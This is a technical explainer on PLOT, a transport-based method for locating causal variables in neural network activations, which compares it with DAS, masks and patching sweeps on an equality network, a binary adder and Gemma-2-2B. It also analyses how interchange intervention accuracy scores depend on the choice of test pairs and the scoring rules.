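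Each variable must therefore spread over at least 13 layers. Without entropy, a variable's row can assign exactly 1/13 to many layers, so the coupling gives no basis for choosing among them. Finer sites force each variable to spread even further. If each site is a block of 32 coordinates, the 26 layers contain 1,872 blocks, and no block can hold more than 1/936 of a row. In the multiple-choice task, Chang and colleagues found that this balanced version chose poor layers for the answer pointer.

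They solve the problem with one-sided unbalanced transport, which keeps the rule for the rows and turns the rule for the columns into a penalty:

```
minimise      Σ Π_ij ‖u_i − v_j‖²  +  ε KL( Π | even table )  +  β KL( column sums | 1/n )
subject to    Σ_j Π_ij = 1/m             for every variable i
```

Every variable must still go somewhere, but a site can now receive less than 1/n, or more. In the mathematical literature, *On the Convergence of Semi-Relaxed Sinkhorn with Marginal Constraint and OT Distance Gaps* (2022) calls such problems semi-relaxed. Sinkhorn's algorithm needs only one change, which follows from a more general rule that Peyré and Cuturi give. The column step becomes

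```
c_j  ←  [ (1/n) / Σ_i r_i G_ij ] ^ ( β / (β + ε) )
```

A very large β makes the exponent almost 1, which restores the balanced version. With β = 0, the exponent is 0 and the column step does nothing. The table shows where each variable's total goes in the small example. The settings ε = 0.5 and β from 0.1 to 3 are the ones Chang and colleagues tried for the multiple-choice handles, though their signatures are longer than those here.

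| β | Right site, no entropy | Irrelevant site, no entropy | Right site, ε = 0.5 | Irrelevant site, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite (balanced) | 67% | 33% | 64% | 33% |
| 3 | 73% | 27% | 68% | 29% |
| 1 | 84% | 16% | 73% | 24% |
| 0.3 | 98% | 2% | 79% | 18% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 0% | 82% | 14% |
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 85% | 12% |

With the entropy penalty, about 3% goes to the other variable's site. The irrelevant site also keeps some of the total at β = 0, since the penalty gives every site a positive share. This does no harm as long as the right site ranks first, because the next stage of PLOT keeps only the top few sites.

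### Without the site constraint, transport becomes a softmax

At β = 0, the only remaining rule concerns the rows, so the problem splits into a separate one for each variable. Vayer and Lasalle (2025), in *A note on the relations between mixture models, maximum-likelihood and entropic optimal transport*, derive the solution of such a problem in closed form. With equal weights for the sites, the share of row i that goes to site j is

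```
m Π_ij  =  exp( −‖u_i − v_j‖² / ε )  /  Σ_k exp( −‖u_i − v_k‖² / ε )
```

This is a softmax, the function that turns a list of scores into positive shares that add up to 1. The squared distance expands to

```
‖u_i − v_j‖²  =  ‖u_i‖²  +  ‖v_j‖²  −  2 u_i · v_j
```

The first term is the same for every site in the row, so it cancels. If all site signatures have the same length, the second cancels too, which leaves

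```
m Π_ij  =  exp( 2 u_i · v_j / ε )  /  Σ_k exp( 2 u_i · v_k / ε )
```

The dot product measures how closely the two signatures point in the same direction. With signatures of length 1, it equals their cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions.

Chang and colleagues test cosine matching as an alternative to transport. It takes the cosine between each variable's signature and each site's, then applies a softmax along each row:

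```
A_ij  =  u_i · v_j / ( ‖u_i‖ ‖v_j‖ )
Π_ij  =  exp( A_ij )  /  Σ_k exp( A_ik )
```

For signatures of length 1, cosine matching gives exactly the row shares of fully relaxed transport with ε = 2. The 78-number signatures have three blocks of length 1, so their squared length is 3 and the two methods agree at ε = 6. A different ε changes the weights within a row but never the order of the sites, so it doesn't affect which layer ranks first, though it does affect a handle that combines several sites. For example, if the 78-number signatures of two sites have cosines of 0.9 and 0.6 with a variable's signature, cosine matching weights the sites 57 to 43, while fully relaxed transport with ε = 0.5 weights them 97 to 3.

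When all site signatures have the same norm, transport adds only the constraint on the sites to a softmax of similarities. When the norms differ, squared distance also depends on the size of the effect. If a variable has the signature (1, 0), a site with (2, 0) is at distance 1, as far away as a site with no effect. Cosine matching gives the site with (2, 0) a perfect score.

The constraint makes variables compete for sites. Take two variables and two sites with these costs:

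| | Site A | Site B |
|---|---|---|
| Variable 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Variable 2 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

A row-wise softmax ranks site A first for both variables. Balanced transport without entropic regularization assigns variable 1 to B and variable 2 to A, because B is nearly as good as A for variable 1 but very poor for variable 2. If the network stores the two variables separately, the transport assignment is probably better. But if both variables are in A, the balance constraint wrongly assigns variable 1 to B.

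The definition of constructive abstraction gives each variable its own group of internal values. This supports competition between small sites but not between whole layers, since one layer can hold several variables in different directions. Lowering β reduces the share that goes to irrelevant sites, but it also weakens this competition.

The other alternative that Chang and colleagues test is IIA matching, which doesn't use signatures. The score A_ij is the IIA of site j for variable i on the fitting data, and the same row-wise softmax turns the scores into weights. Since IIA lies between 0 and 1, the largest weight in a row is at most e ≈ 2.7 times the smallest. This method selects sites by the same criterion later used to judge them, but it can miss partial effects. If three attention heads each supply a third of a variable, swapping any one of them may never change the top token, so all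 three could have an IIA of 0 on the pairs that matter, even though their signatures would still point in the right direction. Neither IIA matching nor signature matching helps when a network keeps two copies of a variable and swapping one of them leaves the output unchanged.

### From a coupling to a handle

To turn row i of the coupling into a handle, Chang and colleagues keep the K sites with the largest weights, rescale those weights to add up to 1, and multiply the whole change by a strength λ. When the sites all lie in one activation vector, the handle is

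```
w_j  =  Π_ij / Σ_{k in top K} Π_ik

h   ←   h_base  +  λ Σ_{j in top K} w_j W_j W_jᵀ ( h_source − h_base )
```

Each term of the sum is an ordinary swap at one site, scaled by λw_j. Suppose the sites don't overlap and all K weights are equal. Every site then moves a fraction λ/K of the way from its base value to its source value, so λ = K gives a plain swap of all K sites together. For a coordinate that is 2 on the base and 5 on the source, with K = 4, the results are

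| λ | Fraction of the way | New value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 2.75 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 1 | 5 |
| 8 | 2 | 8 |

Any λ above K extrapolates past the source. In one run on the network that compares two pairs of objects, the search selected λ = 6 with K = 6 for one variable and λ = 5 with K = 5 for the other. These settings would give plain swaps if the weights were equal. With unequal weights, no λ gives a plain swap at every site. For example, if K = 2, λ = 2 and the weights are 0.8 and 0.2, one site moves by 1.6 times the difference and the other by only 0.4 times.

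On Gemma-2-2B, Chang and colleagues tried K from 1 to 5 and λ from 0.5 to 30. With K = 1 and λ = 30, a coordinate with a base value of 2 and a source value of 5 would be set to 92. The network may never produce such a value when it runs normally, so this handle is weaker evidence about the network's own computation than a plain swap with the same IIA. It still shows that the site's direction can control the output. The strengths they tried include 1, 2 and 4 but not 3 or 5, so the search didn't include a plain swap for three or five equally weighted sites.

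Sites in different layers complicate this further, because each change acts on a state that earlier changes have altered. If an early swap has already moved a later site to its source value, adding the full difference between the two original runs moves that site twice as far in total. Chang and colleagues measure each signature by swapping one site alone, so the coupling does not account for these interactions. They test the combined changes only during calibration.

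### Calibration

Chang and colleagues divide the base/source pairs into fitting, calibration and test sets. They compute signatures on the fitting set. For each variable, they then choose the combination of ε, β, site size, K and λ that gives the highest IIA on the calibration set. They use the test set once, at the end.

For handles built from plain coordinates in Gemma-2-2B, the search covers six block sizes, from 32 to 1,152 coordinates, and limits each handle to 1,152 coordinates in total. That leaves 22 combinations of block size and K. With eight strengths and four values of β, each variable has 22 × 8 × 4 = 704 candidate handles. Picking the best of 704 on 200 pairs inflates its calibration score, so only the test score is a fair estimate.

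### Refining inside a chosen layer

The word "progressive" in PLOT's name refers to splitting the search into stages. Comparing every small block in every layer takes many runs, so Chang and colleagues can first match the variables to whole layers and then divide up only the layers they choose. On Gemma-2-2B, the two-stage version works as follows:

1. Swap the whole final-token vector at each of the 26 layers and compute 26 site signatures.
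2. Compute a 2 × 26 coupling by one-sided unbalanced transport.
3. For each variable, take the six layers with the largest weights and measure the calibration IIA of a full-vector swap at each. Keep the best layer.
4. Divide that layer into blocks of coordinates or groups of principal components, and compute new signatures and a new coupling.
5. Choose K, λ and the other settings on the calibration set, then test the finished handle.

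Staging cuts the altered runs needed for the signatures by a factor of about twelve. The six block sizes divide a layer into 72, 36, 18, 9, 4 and 2 blocks, 141 in all. Without staging, covering 26 layers takes 26 × 141 = 3,666 sites, or 733,200 runs with 200 fitting pairs. The two-stage version needs 26 whole-layer sites and at most 2 × 141 blocks, or at most 61,600 runs. Both versions also need up to 2 × 704 × 200 = 281,600 runs to calibrate the same number of final handles, so staging cuts the total by a factor of about three.

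The first stage saves little computation on a model of this size. Testing a full-vector swap at all 26 layers on 200 calibration pairs for each variable would take 10,400 runs and need no coupling. The first stage takes 5,200 runs to compute the signatures, and testing six layers for each variable adds at least 2,400, for a total of at least 7,600. Transport is more useful when there are thousands of candidates, or when the experimenter wants weights for a handle with several sites.

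The first stage also depends on full-vector swaps, so a layer that holds both the answer pointer and the chosen letter can match the pointer poorly. Taking six layers instead of one helps only if the right layer is among the six, and step 3 can still eliminate that layer based on its full-vector IIA.

In the second stage, an experimenter can run DAS in the chosen layers instead of using transport, a method that Chang and colleagues call PLOT-DAS. With ten subspace sizes and two variables, this takes 20 training runs instead of the 520 needed to cover all 26 layers.

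### Related methods with different goals

Several methods have similar names or parts but solve different problems. *Causal Optimal Transport of Abstractions* (Felekis, Zennaro and colleagues, 2023) applies transport to two explicit causal models of the same system, one more detailed than the other. Its method, COTA, requires both causal graphs, samples from each model with and without interventions, and a list of which intervention in the detailed model corresponds to which in the simpler one. The rules of the two models can be unknown.

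COTA computes a transport plan between the two models' samples for each pair of corresponding interventions. The plans depend on one another because do-calculus, a set of rules for reasoning about interventions, relates a model's distributions under different interventions. Felekis and colleagues impose these relations as constraints and use the list of corresponding interventions in the transport cost. They then combine the plans into one map from states of the detailed model to states of the simpler one, which a PLOT handle doesn't include. But COTA requires the list of corresponding interventions as input, and an experimenter with a neural network is still trying to find that list.

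Activation Transport changes a model's behaviour instead of testing a hypothesis about it. Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations*, collect a neuron's values on two sets of sentences, such as toxic and non-toxic ones, and compute a map T that turns the first distribution into roughly the second. In their main version, T is a straight line fitted to the two sets of values after sorting each. If a neuron takes the values 0, 1 and 2 on toxic sentences and 10, 12 and 14 on non-toxic ones, the line is T(a) = 2a + 10. While the model generates text, they replace the neuron's value a with

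```
(1 − λ) a  +  λ T(a)          with λ between 0 and 1
```

For a = 1, the full map gives 12, and λ = 0.5 gives 6.5. Here λ = 1 always means full transport, whereas in PLOT, λ = 1 is a plain swap only when K = 1. Activation Transport moves one set of activation values onto another, while PLOT uses transport to assign variables to sites and takes the new activation values from a source run. Rodríguez and colleagues also handle several layers differently, applying each layer's map before fitting the next, so that each later map is fitted to activations that already include the earlier changes.

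Input-swap graphs also compare swaps by their effects on the output, but without optimal transport. The experimenter picks a component and a set of inputs, then copies the component's value from every input into every other. Each input is a point in a graph, and two points are linked if the swap leaves the output nearly unchanged. Inputs for which the component has the same meaning should form a cluster, so the experimenter looks at what the inputs in each cluster have in common and guesses which variable the component carries. PLOT searches in the opposite direction, starting with the variables and looking for sites. The number of runs needed for an input-swap graph grows with the square of the number of inputs, so a hundred inputs need about 10,000 runs.

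Both methods rely on output effects, so neither can distinguish variables that affect the output in the same way. Suppose a network adds a and b and reports only whether the sum is even. Swapping a sum of 4 for a sum of 6 does not change the output, so the graph puts these inputs in one cluster. This suggests that the component carries only "even" or "odd", even if it carries the full sum. In PLOT, a causal model with the variable a + b and one with the variable "a + b is even" predict the same output after every swap. The two variables therefore have identical signatures on any set of pairs, and no coupling can show which of them a site carries.

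## Experiments with transport-based site selection

Chang and colleagues tested PLOT on three tasks: comparing two pairs of objects with a very small network, adding binary numbers with a recurrent network, and answering multiple-choice questions with Gemma-2-2B. The first version of their paper, from May 2026, compares PLOT only with DAS. The revision of 4 October adds comparisons with learned masks and with simpler ways of matching variables to sites. It also repeats the Gemma experiment with different settings, and there PLOT looks less impressive than it did in May. The running times in both versions cover the whole search, including calibration and testing, but not training the network.

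### Comparing two pairs of objects

The equality task comes from the first DAS experiment. A network decides whether two pairs of objects are either both equal or both unequal. There are 100 possible objects, each given to the network as a fixed list of four numbers. The network has three hidden layers of 16 neurons and made no errors on 10,000 validation inputs. The causal model has one variable per pair, for whether its two objects are equal.

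The network has only 48 hidden neurons, so PLOT can treat each one as a site and finish in one stage. Chang and colleagues computed signatures from the changes in output probabilities over 1,000 pairs and solved a single balanced transport problem for both variables and all 48 neurons. Then they tried up to 20 neurons and 80 strengths for each variable's handle. DAS had to train a separate rotation for each combination of variable, layer and subspace size, for a total of 2 × 3 × 16 = 96 rotations.

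In the October version, PLOT had an average IIA of 0.993 and took 3.9 seconds, while DAS had 0.997 and took 184 seconds. The May figures were similar. PLOT had 0.991 and took 4.4 seconds, while DAS had 0.995 and took 131 seconds. The entropy setting ε had little effect unless it was close to zero, where small errors in the signatures could change the ranking of the sites.

It is a little surprising that unrotated neurons work so well here, because the brute-force search by Geiger and colleagues never got above 0.64 with neurons on this task. Unlike that search, PLOT can select neurons that aren't adjacent, combine neurons from different layers, and change them by more than a plain swap would. The two networks were also trained separately, and the one used here may represent each equality in something closer to a single neuron.

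In one May run, the handle for the first equality was a single neuron in the third layer. The intervention moved this neuron by 7.4 times the difference between its values on the base and source inputs. It scored 0.968, but a result at that strength is weaker evidence than one from a plain swap.

### Carries in a recurrent adder

A recurrent network takes its input in steps and keeps a hidden state, a vector that it updates at every step. Chang and colleagues trained one to add two 4-bit numbers, starting from the rightmost digits. To add 0011 and 0001, the network first receives 1 and 1, which give the digit 0 and a carry of 1. Next it receives 1 and 0, which with the carry again give 0 and a carry of 1. The variables under test are the three carries that pass from one step to the next.

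The experiment used two trained versions of the model, with hidden states of 8 and 16 numbers, and both got all 256 possible sums right. Each sum served as a base and was paired with 26 sources. Eight of the sources each flip one input digit, and the other 18 change a chosen carry.

PLOT first matches the three carries to the hidden states after the four steps, then searches for a handle within the state chosen for each carry. The second stage is necessary because the network predicts each digit of the sum from the state at the same step, so a state must hold both a digit and a carry. Suppose the lowest digits are 0 and 0 in the base and 1 and 0 in the source. The carry is 0 in both, so swapping it should not change the output. But swapping the whole state also copies the digit, which changes the lowest digit of the sum from 0 to 1.

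The May version gives these averages over ten runs:

| Method | IIA, 8 numbers | Seconds | IIA, 16 numbers | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLOT, plain coordinates | 0.823 | 20 | 0.832 | 34 |
| PLOT, principal components | 0.937 | 20 | 0.941 | 32 |
| PLOT, then DAS in the chosen state | 0.974 | 44 | 0.974 | 64 |
| Full DAS | 0.976 | 96 | 0.984 | 211 |

Using principal components raises the score by about 0.11 with no extra compute. The carries probably lie along directions that mix several coordinates, as p and q do in the rotated AND network. DAS scores even higher because it can fit its directions to the carry.

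For the larger network, running DAS only in the chosen states takes 15 rotations (three carries times five sizes) instead of 60. The total time falls to a little under a third of what it was, rather than a quarter, because the first stage also takes time.

In the run that Chang and colleagues illustrate, the first stage assigned the first carry to the state after the first step, the second carry to the next state, and so on. This task was easy because the order in which the network receives the digits already implies the assignment, and there were only four sites to choose from. The adder therefore tests whether the method recovers a known answer.

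### Multiple-choice questions on Gemma-2-2B

For the multiple-choice task, the variables are again the answer pointer and the answer token. The public dataset of Mueller and colleagues has only 210 rows, so Chang and colleagues generated 10,000 prompts in the same format. They used only pairs where Gemma answers both the base and the source prompts correctly. All sites are at the final token. In October, they limited every PLOT handle and every DAS subspace to 1,152 dimensions, half the length of the vector.

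These are the October results for the two-stage version of PLOT, averaged over five runs:

| Method | Answer pointer | Answer token | Average | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full DAS | 0.922 | 0.870 | 0.896 | about 8.5 hours |
| PLOT, principal components | 0.764 | 0.958 | 0.861 | 67.5 minutes |
| PLOT, plain coordinates | 0.763 | 0.903 | 0.833 | 49 minutes |

On average, PLOT with principal components scores 0.035 lower in IIA and finishes in about an eighth of the time. Its IIA is 0.158 lower on the pointer but 0.088 higher on the token. The pointer scores were also unstable, with a standard deviation of 0.110 between runs.

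The gain on the token matters much less than the loss on the pointer, because late full-vector swaps pass the token test almost automatically. In the May runs, full-vector swaps at layers 23 and 24 scored between 0.95 and 0.98 before any search inside the layer. A handle made of principal components can come close to a full-vector swap with few directions, because the 200 fitting pairs contain at most 400 prompts, whose activations can vary in at most 399 directions, and the size limit allows a handle to include all of those directions. DAS has to learn its directions from the same 200 pairs, which probably explains its lower score here.

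The pointer is the variable used to test the causal model, and DAS is clearly better at isolating it. Mueller and colleagues found the same reversal in Gemma-2-2B on grade-school science questions. At the best layer, DAS scored 88% for the pointer and a mask over principal components scored 81%, while for the token the mask scored 98% and DAS scored 94%.

Chang and colleagues also ran a mask over principal components on their own task. It reached an average IIA of 0.857 in 15 minutes, while PLOT, also using principal components, reached 0.861 in 67.5 minutes. PLOT's average had a standard deviation of 0.053 between runs, so the difference of 0.004 is too small to show that either method is more accurate. The mask learns how many components to include, so it doesn't need PLOT's long search over group sizes and strengths. PLOT needs no gradients, which could matter for a model too large to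 differentiate through on the available hardware. On Gemma-2-2B, though, an experimenter who wants to find a place to intervene quickly has little reason to prefer transport to a mask.

### What changed from May

The May version of the same experiment made a much stronger case for PLOT:

| Method, May version | Answer pointer | Answer token | Average | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full DAS | 0.895 | 0.968 | 0.931 | 3.6 hours |
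| PLOT, principal components | 0.855 | 0.885 | 0.870 | 3.1 minutes |
| PLOT, plain coordinates | 0.838 | 0.985 | 0.911 | 3.4 minutes |

PLOT with plain coordinates was about 64 times faster than full DAS in May, but only about ten times faster in October. Most of the difference comes from a larger search for a handle. Chang and colleagues tried at most 96 handles per variable on 100 calibration pairs in May, and 704 on 200 pairs in October. Including those used for signatures, the number of altered runs rose about sixfold, from about 56,000 to about 346,000. They also moved from H100 GPUs to slower A40s, which would explain why full DAS took more than twice as long in October even though it trained slightly fewer rotations.

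With the larger search, test scores for plain coordinates fell on both variables. The two versions use different test sets and size limits, so their scores aren't directly comparable.

DAS lost almost 0.1 on the answer token, and here the cause is easier to see. The May sweep included subspaces of 2,304 dimensions, the full length of the vector. In the run for which the paper lists sizes, DAS selected that size for the token, which makes the intervention a full-vector swap. The October limit of 1,152 dimensions rules this out, which lowers the DAS score but makes it more informative, because the handle must now leave at least half of the vector's dimensions unchanged.

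The paper's ICML 2026 listing still has the May abstract, in which Chang and colleagues call transport-only handles "exceedingly fast". That is still true for the equality network, but on Gemma-2-2B the October search for such a handle takes longer than either training a mask or using PLOT only to choose the layers and then training DAS there.

### Counting the rotations

That last combination, PLOT-guided DAS, trains 20 rotations instead of 520 because it covers one layer per variable instead of 26. Full DAS takes eight and a half hours, or about a minute per rotation, so 20 rotations take about 20 minutes. PLOT-guided DAS takes about 25 minutes in total, roughly a twentieth of the time for full DAS, which leaves about five minutes for choosing the layers and for testing.

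In May, with 11 sizes, the guided version trained 22 rotations and the full sweep trained 572. This was the same ratio as before, but the guided version was only 11 times faster (19 minutes against 3.6 hours). Its rotations took more than 40 seconds each, compared with an average of 23 in the full sweep, probably because training stops early when it makes no progress, so the full sweep spends less time at layers without the variable than at layers with it. Counting rotations can therefore overstate the time saved.

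In May, guided DAS was about as accurate as full DAS, averaging 0.9313 against 0.9310. Its pointer score was slightly lower (0.883 against 0.895) and its token score slightly higher. In October, full DAS had the highest average of the nine methods compared.

*PLOT-DAS*, an outside submission to MIB, achieved a similar reduction in training on other tasks. It trained rotations at two to six sites instead of 72 for each combination of task, model and variable.

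### Would a plain patching sweep save as much?

The drop from 520 rotations to 20 comes entirely from choosing one layer per variable before training. Any method that does this gives the same count, so the transport step improves on a simpler method only if it picks better layers or picks them with less work.

A simpler method is to swap the full vector at each of the 26 layers and, for each variable, keep the layer with the highest calibration IIA. PLOT's first stage also swaps full vectors at every layer to compute its signatures, but it compares calibration IIA only among the six layers with the largest weights. The two methods choose the same layer unless the one with the highest calibration IIA is outside those six, in which case the simpler method's choice scores higher than PLOT's.

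Narrowing the choice to six layers saves little work, because the full plain sweep takes only 10,400 altered runs. Training a single DAS rotation on 200 pairs for up to 100 rounds can take more compute than that, with 20,000 forward passes and as many backward passes. On Gemma-2-2B, plain patching should therefore save almost as much work as PLOT does.

Chang and colleagues come close to testing this in their October ablations. They replaced transport with either cosine matching or IIA matching in both stages of the plain-coordinate version of PLOT. In the first stage, IIA matching is in effect a patching sweep.

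| Matching rule | Signature | Answer pointer | Answer token | Average | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transport | Default | 0.763 | 0.903 | 0.833 | 49 |
| Transport | KL | 0.825 | 0.899 | 0.862 | 41 |
| Cosine | Default | 0.696 | 0.904 | 0.800 | 16 |
| Cosine | KL | 0.758 | 0.903 | 0.831 | 17 |
| IIA | None | 0.785 | 0.921 | 0.853 | 24 |

IIA matching scored higher than transport with the default signature and took half the time. It came within 0.01 of transport with the KL signature. These differences are small compared with the variation between runs, as the averages had standard deviations of 0.016 to 0.052. The token scores are nearly the same in every row, so the choice of rule matters mainly for the pointer.

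Transport beat cosine matching by about 0.03 with either signature, but it also had 704 candidate handles per variable, while the other two rules had 176 each, because the search covered four values of β, a setting only transport has. The extra candidates also account for most of transport's longer running time, since calibrating handles takes far more runs than computing signatures. Giving all three rules the same number of candidates would show how much of the 0.03 is due to the matching itself.

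Chang and colleagues describe IIA matching as a strong comparator, but they keep transport as the default because it matches all variables and sites in a single problem, can leave irrelevant sites mostly unmatched, and has a well-developed theory. These are reasonable grounds for studying transport further, but they give someone working on a 26-layer model little reason to use it instead of a patching sweep.

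### Balanced transport picks the wrong layers

Transport can also do much worse than a plain sweep if the constraint on the sites is too strict. Balanced transport chose layer 6 for the answer pointer in all four May runs, and a full-vector swap there scored 0.000. The October runs show the same failure. The method keeps the best-scoring of six layers, so all six must have scored 0.

The constraint probably causes this, since it spreads each variable over at least 13 layers. The answer token matches the late layers well and takes most of their share. This leaves the pointer with the early layers, which don't yet contain anything about the answer at the final token.

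One-sided transport solved the problem. In May it chose layer 17 or 18 for the pointer, with scores from 0.67 to 0.80, and in some October runs it chose layer 19. For the token, both versions of transport chose the same layers in every May run. A plain sweep would also have avoided the failure, because it would never choose a layer that scored 0 over one that scored 0.7.

### The best signature depends on the number of stages

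The October version also compares signatures, using one-sided transport throughout. The one-stage searches skip choosing a layer. The table gives the average IIA over both variables.

| Search | Default signature | KL signature |
|---|---|---|
| One stage, plain coordinates | 0.596 | 0.009 |
| One stage, principal components | 0.838 | 0.484 |
| Two stages, plain coordinates | 0.833 | 0.862 |
| Two stages, principal components | 0.861 | 0.866 |

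With two stages, the choice of signature makes little difference, and the total-variation signature falls in between at 0.844 for plain coordinates. The KL signature did reduce the standard deviation of the pointer scores for plain coordinates from 0.103 to 0.030, possibly because it avoids the cancellation in the default signature's averages.

With one stage and plain coordinates, the KL signature fails almost completely. Its IIA is 0.0085, so the chosen handles produced the predicted answer less than 1% of the time. One possible reason is that Chang and colleagues don't rescale this signature. Swapping 32 coordinates in one layer hardly changes the output, so hundreds of small sites have signatures close to zero, and the matching can barely distinguish them. But the search also included blocks of 1,152 coordinates, which should have visible effects, so the lack of rescaling can't be the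 whole explanation.

Even the default signature is unreliable when the search doesn't choose a layer first. For plain coordinates, it averages 0.596 with a standard deviation of 0.278, so some runs did well and others failed badly. The one-stage searches were also slower, taking about 113 minutes for plain coordinates and 125 for principal components. Choosing a layer first therefore improves both speed and accuracy, and a patching sweep is another way to choose it.

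## How a chosen site is scored

The same intervention at the same site can get very different interchange intervention accuracies (IIAs), depending on which base/source pairs the experimenter tests, what they count as the predicted answer, whether they also used the same data to choose the site, and how they combine results from several layers into one score. These choices can change a score by more than the differences between methods in the multiple-choice experiment.

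### Sensitive and invariant pairs

A pair is sensitive for a variable if the source changes the variable's value, and invariant if it doesn't. On an invariant pair the causal model predicts no change in the output, so an intervention that does nothing passes as long as the network gets the base input right. If 80% of the test pairs are invariant, doing nothing scores about 0.8.

It's easy to accidentally build a test set on which doing nothing scores well. The equality task has 100 possible objects, so two objects drawn at random are equal 1% of the time. If every base and source were drawn at random, the first equality would differ between them in only 2 × 0.01 × 0.99, or about 2%, of pairs, and doing nothing would score 0.98. The binary adder has a similar problem with the eight sources that each flip one input digit. Only flips of the two lowest digits can change the first carry, and each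 does so for half of the bases, so doing nothing scores 0.875 for that carry. Adding sources that directly target the carries raises the share of pairs in which a carry differs.

Write p for the share of sensitive pairs, and call the IIA on sensitive pairs the sensitivity score and the IIA on invariant pairs the invariance score. The overall score is then

```
IIA  =  p × sensitivity  +  (1 − p) × invariance
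```

The table applies this to three made-up interventions.

| Intervention | Sensitivity | Invariance | IIA, p = 0.2 | IIA, p = 0.5 | IIA, p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 0 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Copies too much | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| Copies mostly the variable | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.82 |

The ranking of the first two interventions reverses as p grows, although the interventions themselves stay the same. Chang and colleagues criticise earlier work, including the first DAS experiments and MIB, for mixing the two kinds of pair in one test set. For the equality network and the adder, they test each handle on each kind separately and weight the two scores equally, so an intervention that does nothing scores 0.5. In MIB's version of RAVEL, Mueller and colleagues include equal numbers of the two kinds, which gives the same baseline but doesn't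 show which kind of pair a method gets wrong.

Scoring sensitive and invariant pairs separately for the equality network shows a difference between DAS and PLOT that the overall averages don't show. DAS scored about 0.994 on sensitive pairs and above 0.999 on invariant ones, so nearly all its errors were failures to produce a required change. For the second equality, PLOT scored 0.991 on sensitive pairs and 0.990 on invariant ones, so it also sometimes changed an answer that should have stayed the same.

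Some invariant pairs are also much easier to pass than others. If base and source agree on both equalities, they have the same answer, so even swapping the whole last layer passes. If they agree on the first equality but differ on the second, they have opposite answers, so a swap that copies everything fails the test for the first equality. Only this second kind of pair tests whether swapping the site leaves the other variable unchanged. The calibration pairs Chang and colleagues built for this task each change exactly one equality, so every invariant pair for one variable is a sensitive pair for the other.

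For the multiple-choice task, they calibrated and tested on sensitive pairs only, with 200 test pairs for each variable. Not intervening then scores 0, so a high score means the intervention changed the output as predicted. But the test can't detect an intervention that changes the output when the variable stays the same, which is a real risk at high strengths. Suppose the correct option is third in both base and source, but the letters differ. A site that carries only the answer pointer should have nearly the same value in both runs, so a plain swap should do very little. But λ = 30, the highest strength in their search, multiplies any small difference by 30, which could change the answer. Calibrating on sensitive pairs doesn't penalize this. The sources with new letters and unchanged colours would have supplied the missing invariant pairs for the pointer.

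### Telling the answer's position from its letter

A pair can be sensitive for two variables at once, so a site that carries the wrong one may pass. In the banana example, this happens when the source only reorders the colours, because both variables then predict the same letter. Suppose the test set contained equal numbers of sources with reordered colours, new letters, and both changes. A site that carried only the letter would still score 1/2 on the pointer test, which leaves out the pairs with only new letters because they aren't sensitive for the pointer. A site that carried only the pointer would score 1/3 on the letter test. Scoring each kind of source separately would show the problem, since on the pointer test the letter-only site would score 1 on the reordered colours and 0 when both change.

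None of these kinds of source is designed to change the pointer and keep the letter. An experimenter could create such a source by reordering the options while keeping each letter with its colour, so that "C. yellow" becomes the second option. Swapping the pointer should then make the network output B, the base's second letter, while swapping the letter should leave the output at C. The pair would therefore be invariant for the letter and sensitive for the pointer. The experimenter would first have to check that the network still answers correctly when the letters are out of order.

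The carry in two-digit addition raises the same problem, because it's easy to confuse with the whole sum of the units column. Mueller and colleagues include sources that target the carry, and Chang and colleagues followed them in the binary adder. How well a source works depends on its digits. Take the base 25 + 13 = 38, which has no carry, and three sources that do have one:

| Source | After swapping the carry | After swapping the units sum | After swapping everything |
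|---|---|---|---|
| 47 + 35 = 82 | 48 | 42 | 82 |
| 27 + 15 = 42 | 48 | 42 | 42 |
| 49 + 39 = 88 | 48 | 48 | 88 |

The source 47 + 35 gives a different output for each of the three possibilities. With 27 + 15, an output of 42 shows that the swap copied more than the carry, but not how much more. With 49 + 39, copying the units sum gives the same output as copying the carry, because the source's units digit equals the base's. An experimenter can work out such a table from the causal models alone and discard uninformative pairs before running the network.

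### What counts as the predicted answer

For a multiple-choice prompt, Chang and colleagues take the highest-scoring token in the whole vocabulary, remove surrounding spaces and convert it to upper case. The swap passes only if the result is exactly the predicted letter. They write that MIB's evaluation is looser, checking only whether the predicted letter, preceded by a space, appears anywhere in the generated text.

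The MIB paper doesn't confirm this. Mueller and colleagues define IIA by whether the network and the causal model produce the same output token or tokens, which doesn't involve searching for a letter. If Chang and colleagues are right, the rule is in the benchmark's code and makes its scoring looser than the published definition suggests.

The two rules can disagree in both directions. Suppose the causal model predicts C, and the search is case-sensitive:

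| Generated text | Exact match of the top token | Search for a space followed by C |
|---|---|---|
| " C" | Pass | Pass |
| "C", with no space | Pass | Fail |
| " c" | Pass | Fail |
| " Cyan" | Fail | Pass |
| " A or C" | Fail | Pass |
| " The answer is C" | Fail | Pass |

The last row is debatable, because the model did give the predicted answer, only later than the exact rule allows. In the row above it, the search rule is clearly wrong. The rules differ more when the model generates more tokens, because longer text is more likely to contain the letter by accident. If the model generates a single token that is nearly always a letter with a space before it, the rules will give almost the same scores.

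A third option is to compare only the scores of the four letters in the prompt, but this ignores damage to the rest of the output. If an intervention makes a line break the most probable next token and C the second most probable, the swap fails under exact match but passes under this rule. PLOT's default signature has a similar limitation because it uses only the logits of the 26 capital letters. A site that pushes the model away from answering with a letter can still match a variable well, and the experimenter finds out only during calibration, which uses the full vocabulary.

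Partial credit brings back the do-nothing problem. The binary adder outputs five digits, and changing the first carry always changes the second digit from the right and sometimes the digits to its left. If an experimenter scored each digit separately, doing nothing would get up to four of the five digits right, for a score of up to 0.8, even on a sensitive pair.

The network's own errors also affect the score. Chang and colleagues keep only prompts that Gemma answers correctly, so the network's mistakes don't count against a site, but the resulting IIA describes only inputs that the network gets right.

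### Sampling error

Even with fixed rules, a score from a few hundred pairs is uncertain. If a site's true accuracy is q and the n test pairs are independent, the standard error is

```
standard error  =  √( q (1 − q) / n )
```

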